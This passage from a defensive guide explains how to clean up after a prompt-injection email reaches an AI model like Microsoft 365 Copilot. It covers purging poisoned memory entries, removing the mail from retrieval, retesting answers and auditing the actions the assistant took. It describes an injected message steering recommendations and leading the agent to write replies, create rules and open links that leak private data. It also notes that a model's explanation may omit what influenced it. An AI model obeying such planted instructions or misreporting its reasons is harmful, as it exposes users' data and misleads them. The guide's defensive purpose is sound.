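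The user should do most of the cleanup of **memory entries**, because they know which preferences are real. Before deleting a suspicious entry, the user should write down its wording and date, which may help identify the message it came from. Microsoft recommends deleting any entry the user doesn't remember creating, and considering a full reset after clicking a questionable link. A reset is safer but also removes entries the user wanted to keep, such as a note about a nut allergy. The user should also delete any old chat that contains the request, because it can bring the request back.

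**Removing the message from retrieval** is easy in one mailbox but harder in a company where hundreds of people received it. Microsoft's rule for outside mail helps because it also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on. When Office 365 IT Pros tested this with a message from Google about payments, the message stayed in the inbox but Copilot could no longer find it. After deleting a message, anyone can check whether the assistant still finds it by asking about a distinctive phrase in it.

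**Asking the questions again** shows whether the repair worked. The user should start a new chat and ask each question several times, because answers vary by chance. A changed answer doesn't prove that the suspicious message was responsible. If the administrator has just excluded all outside mail, the assistant has lost access to many other messages, and Office 365 IT Pros warns that the same question can then produce a different answer.

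Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. A reference to the coat shop's email would be a useful clue. A plausible explanation that doesn't cite the email is only weak evidence that the email had no effect, since the model may leave out the entry that influenced the answer.

**The review of actions** should cover everything the assistant had permission to do since the message arrived. Users can find replies they didn't write, rules they didn't create and appointments they didn't make. They usually can't see which links the assistant opened. An administrator may have a log of those links, but the company's own records wouldn't show a leak like ShadowLeak.

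Microsoft also alerts administrators to injection attempts against Microsoft 365 Copilot. In describing these alerts, Microsoft mentions instructions in SharePoint files (documents that colleagues share) but not in email, so a suspicious message could be harmful even if no alert appears.

Deleting the message won't recover any private data that has already leaked, but the user can change exposed passwords and warn the people whose information was in the mail. Someone with a personal account has no administrator to ask for logs, so they should report the message to the provider and offer the saved original.
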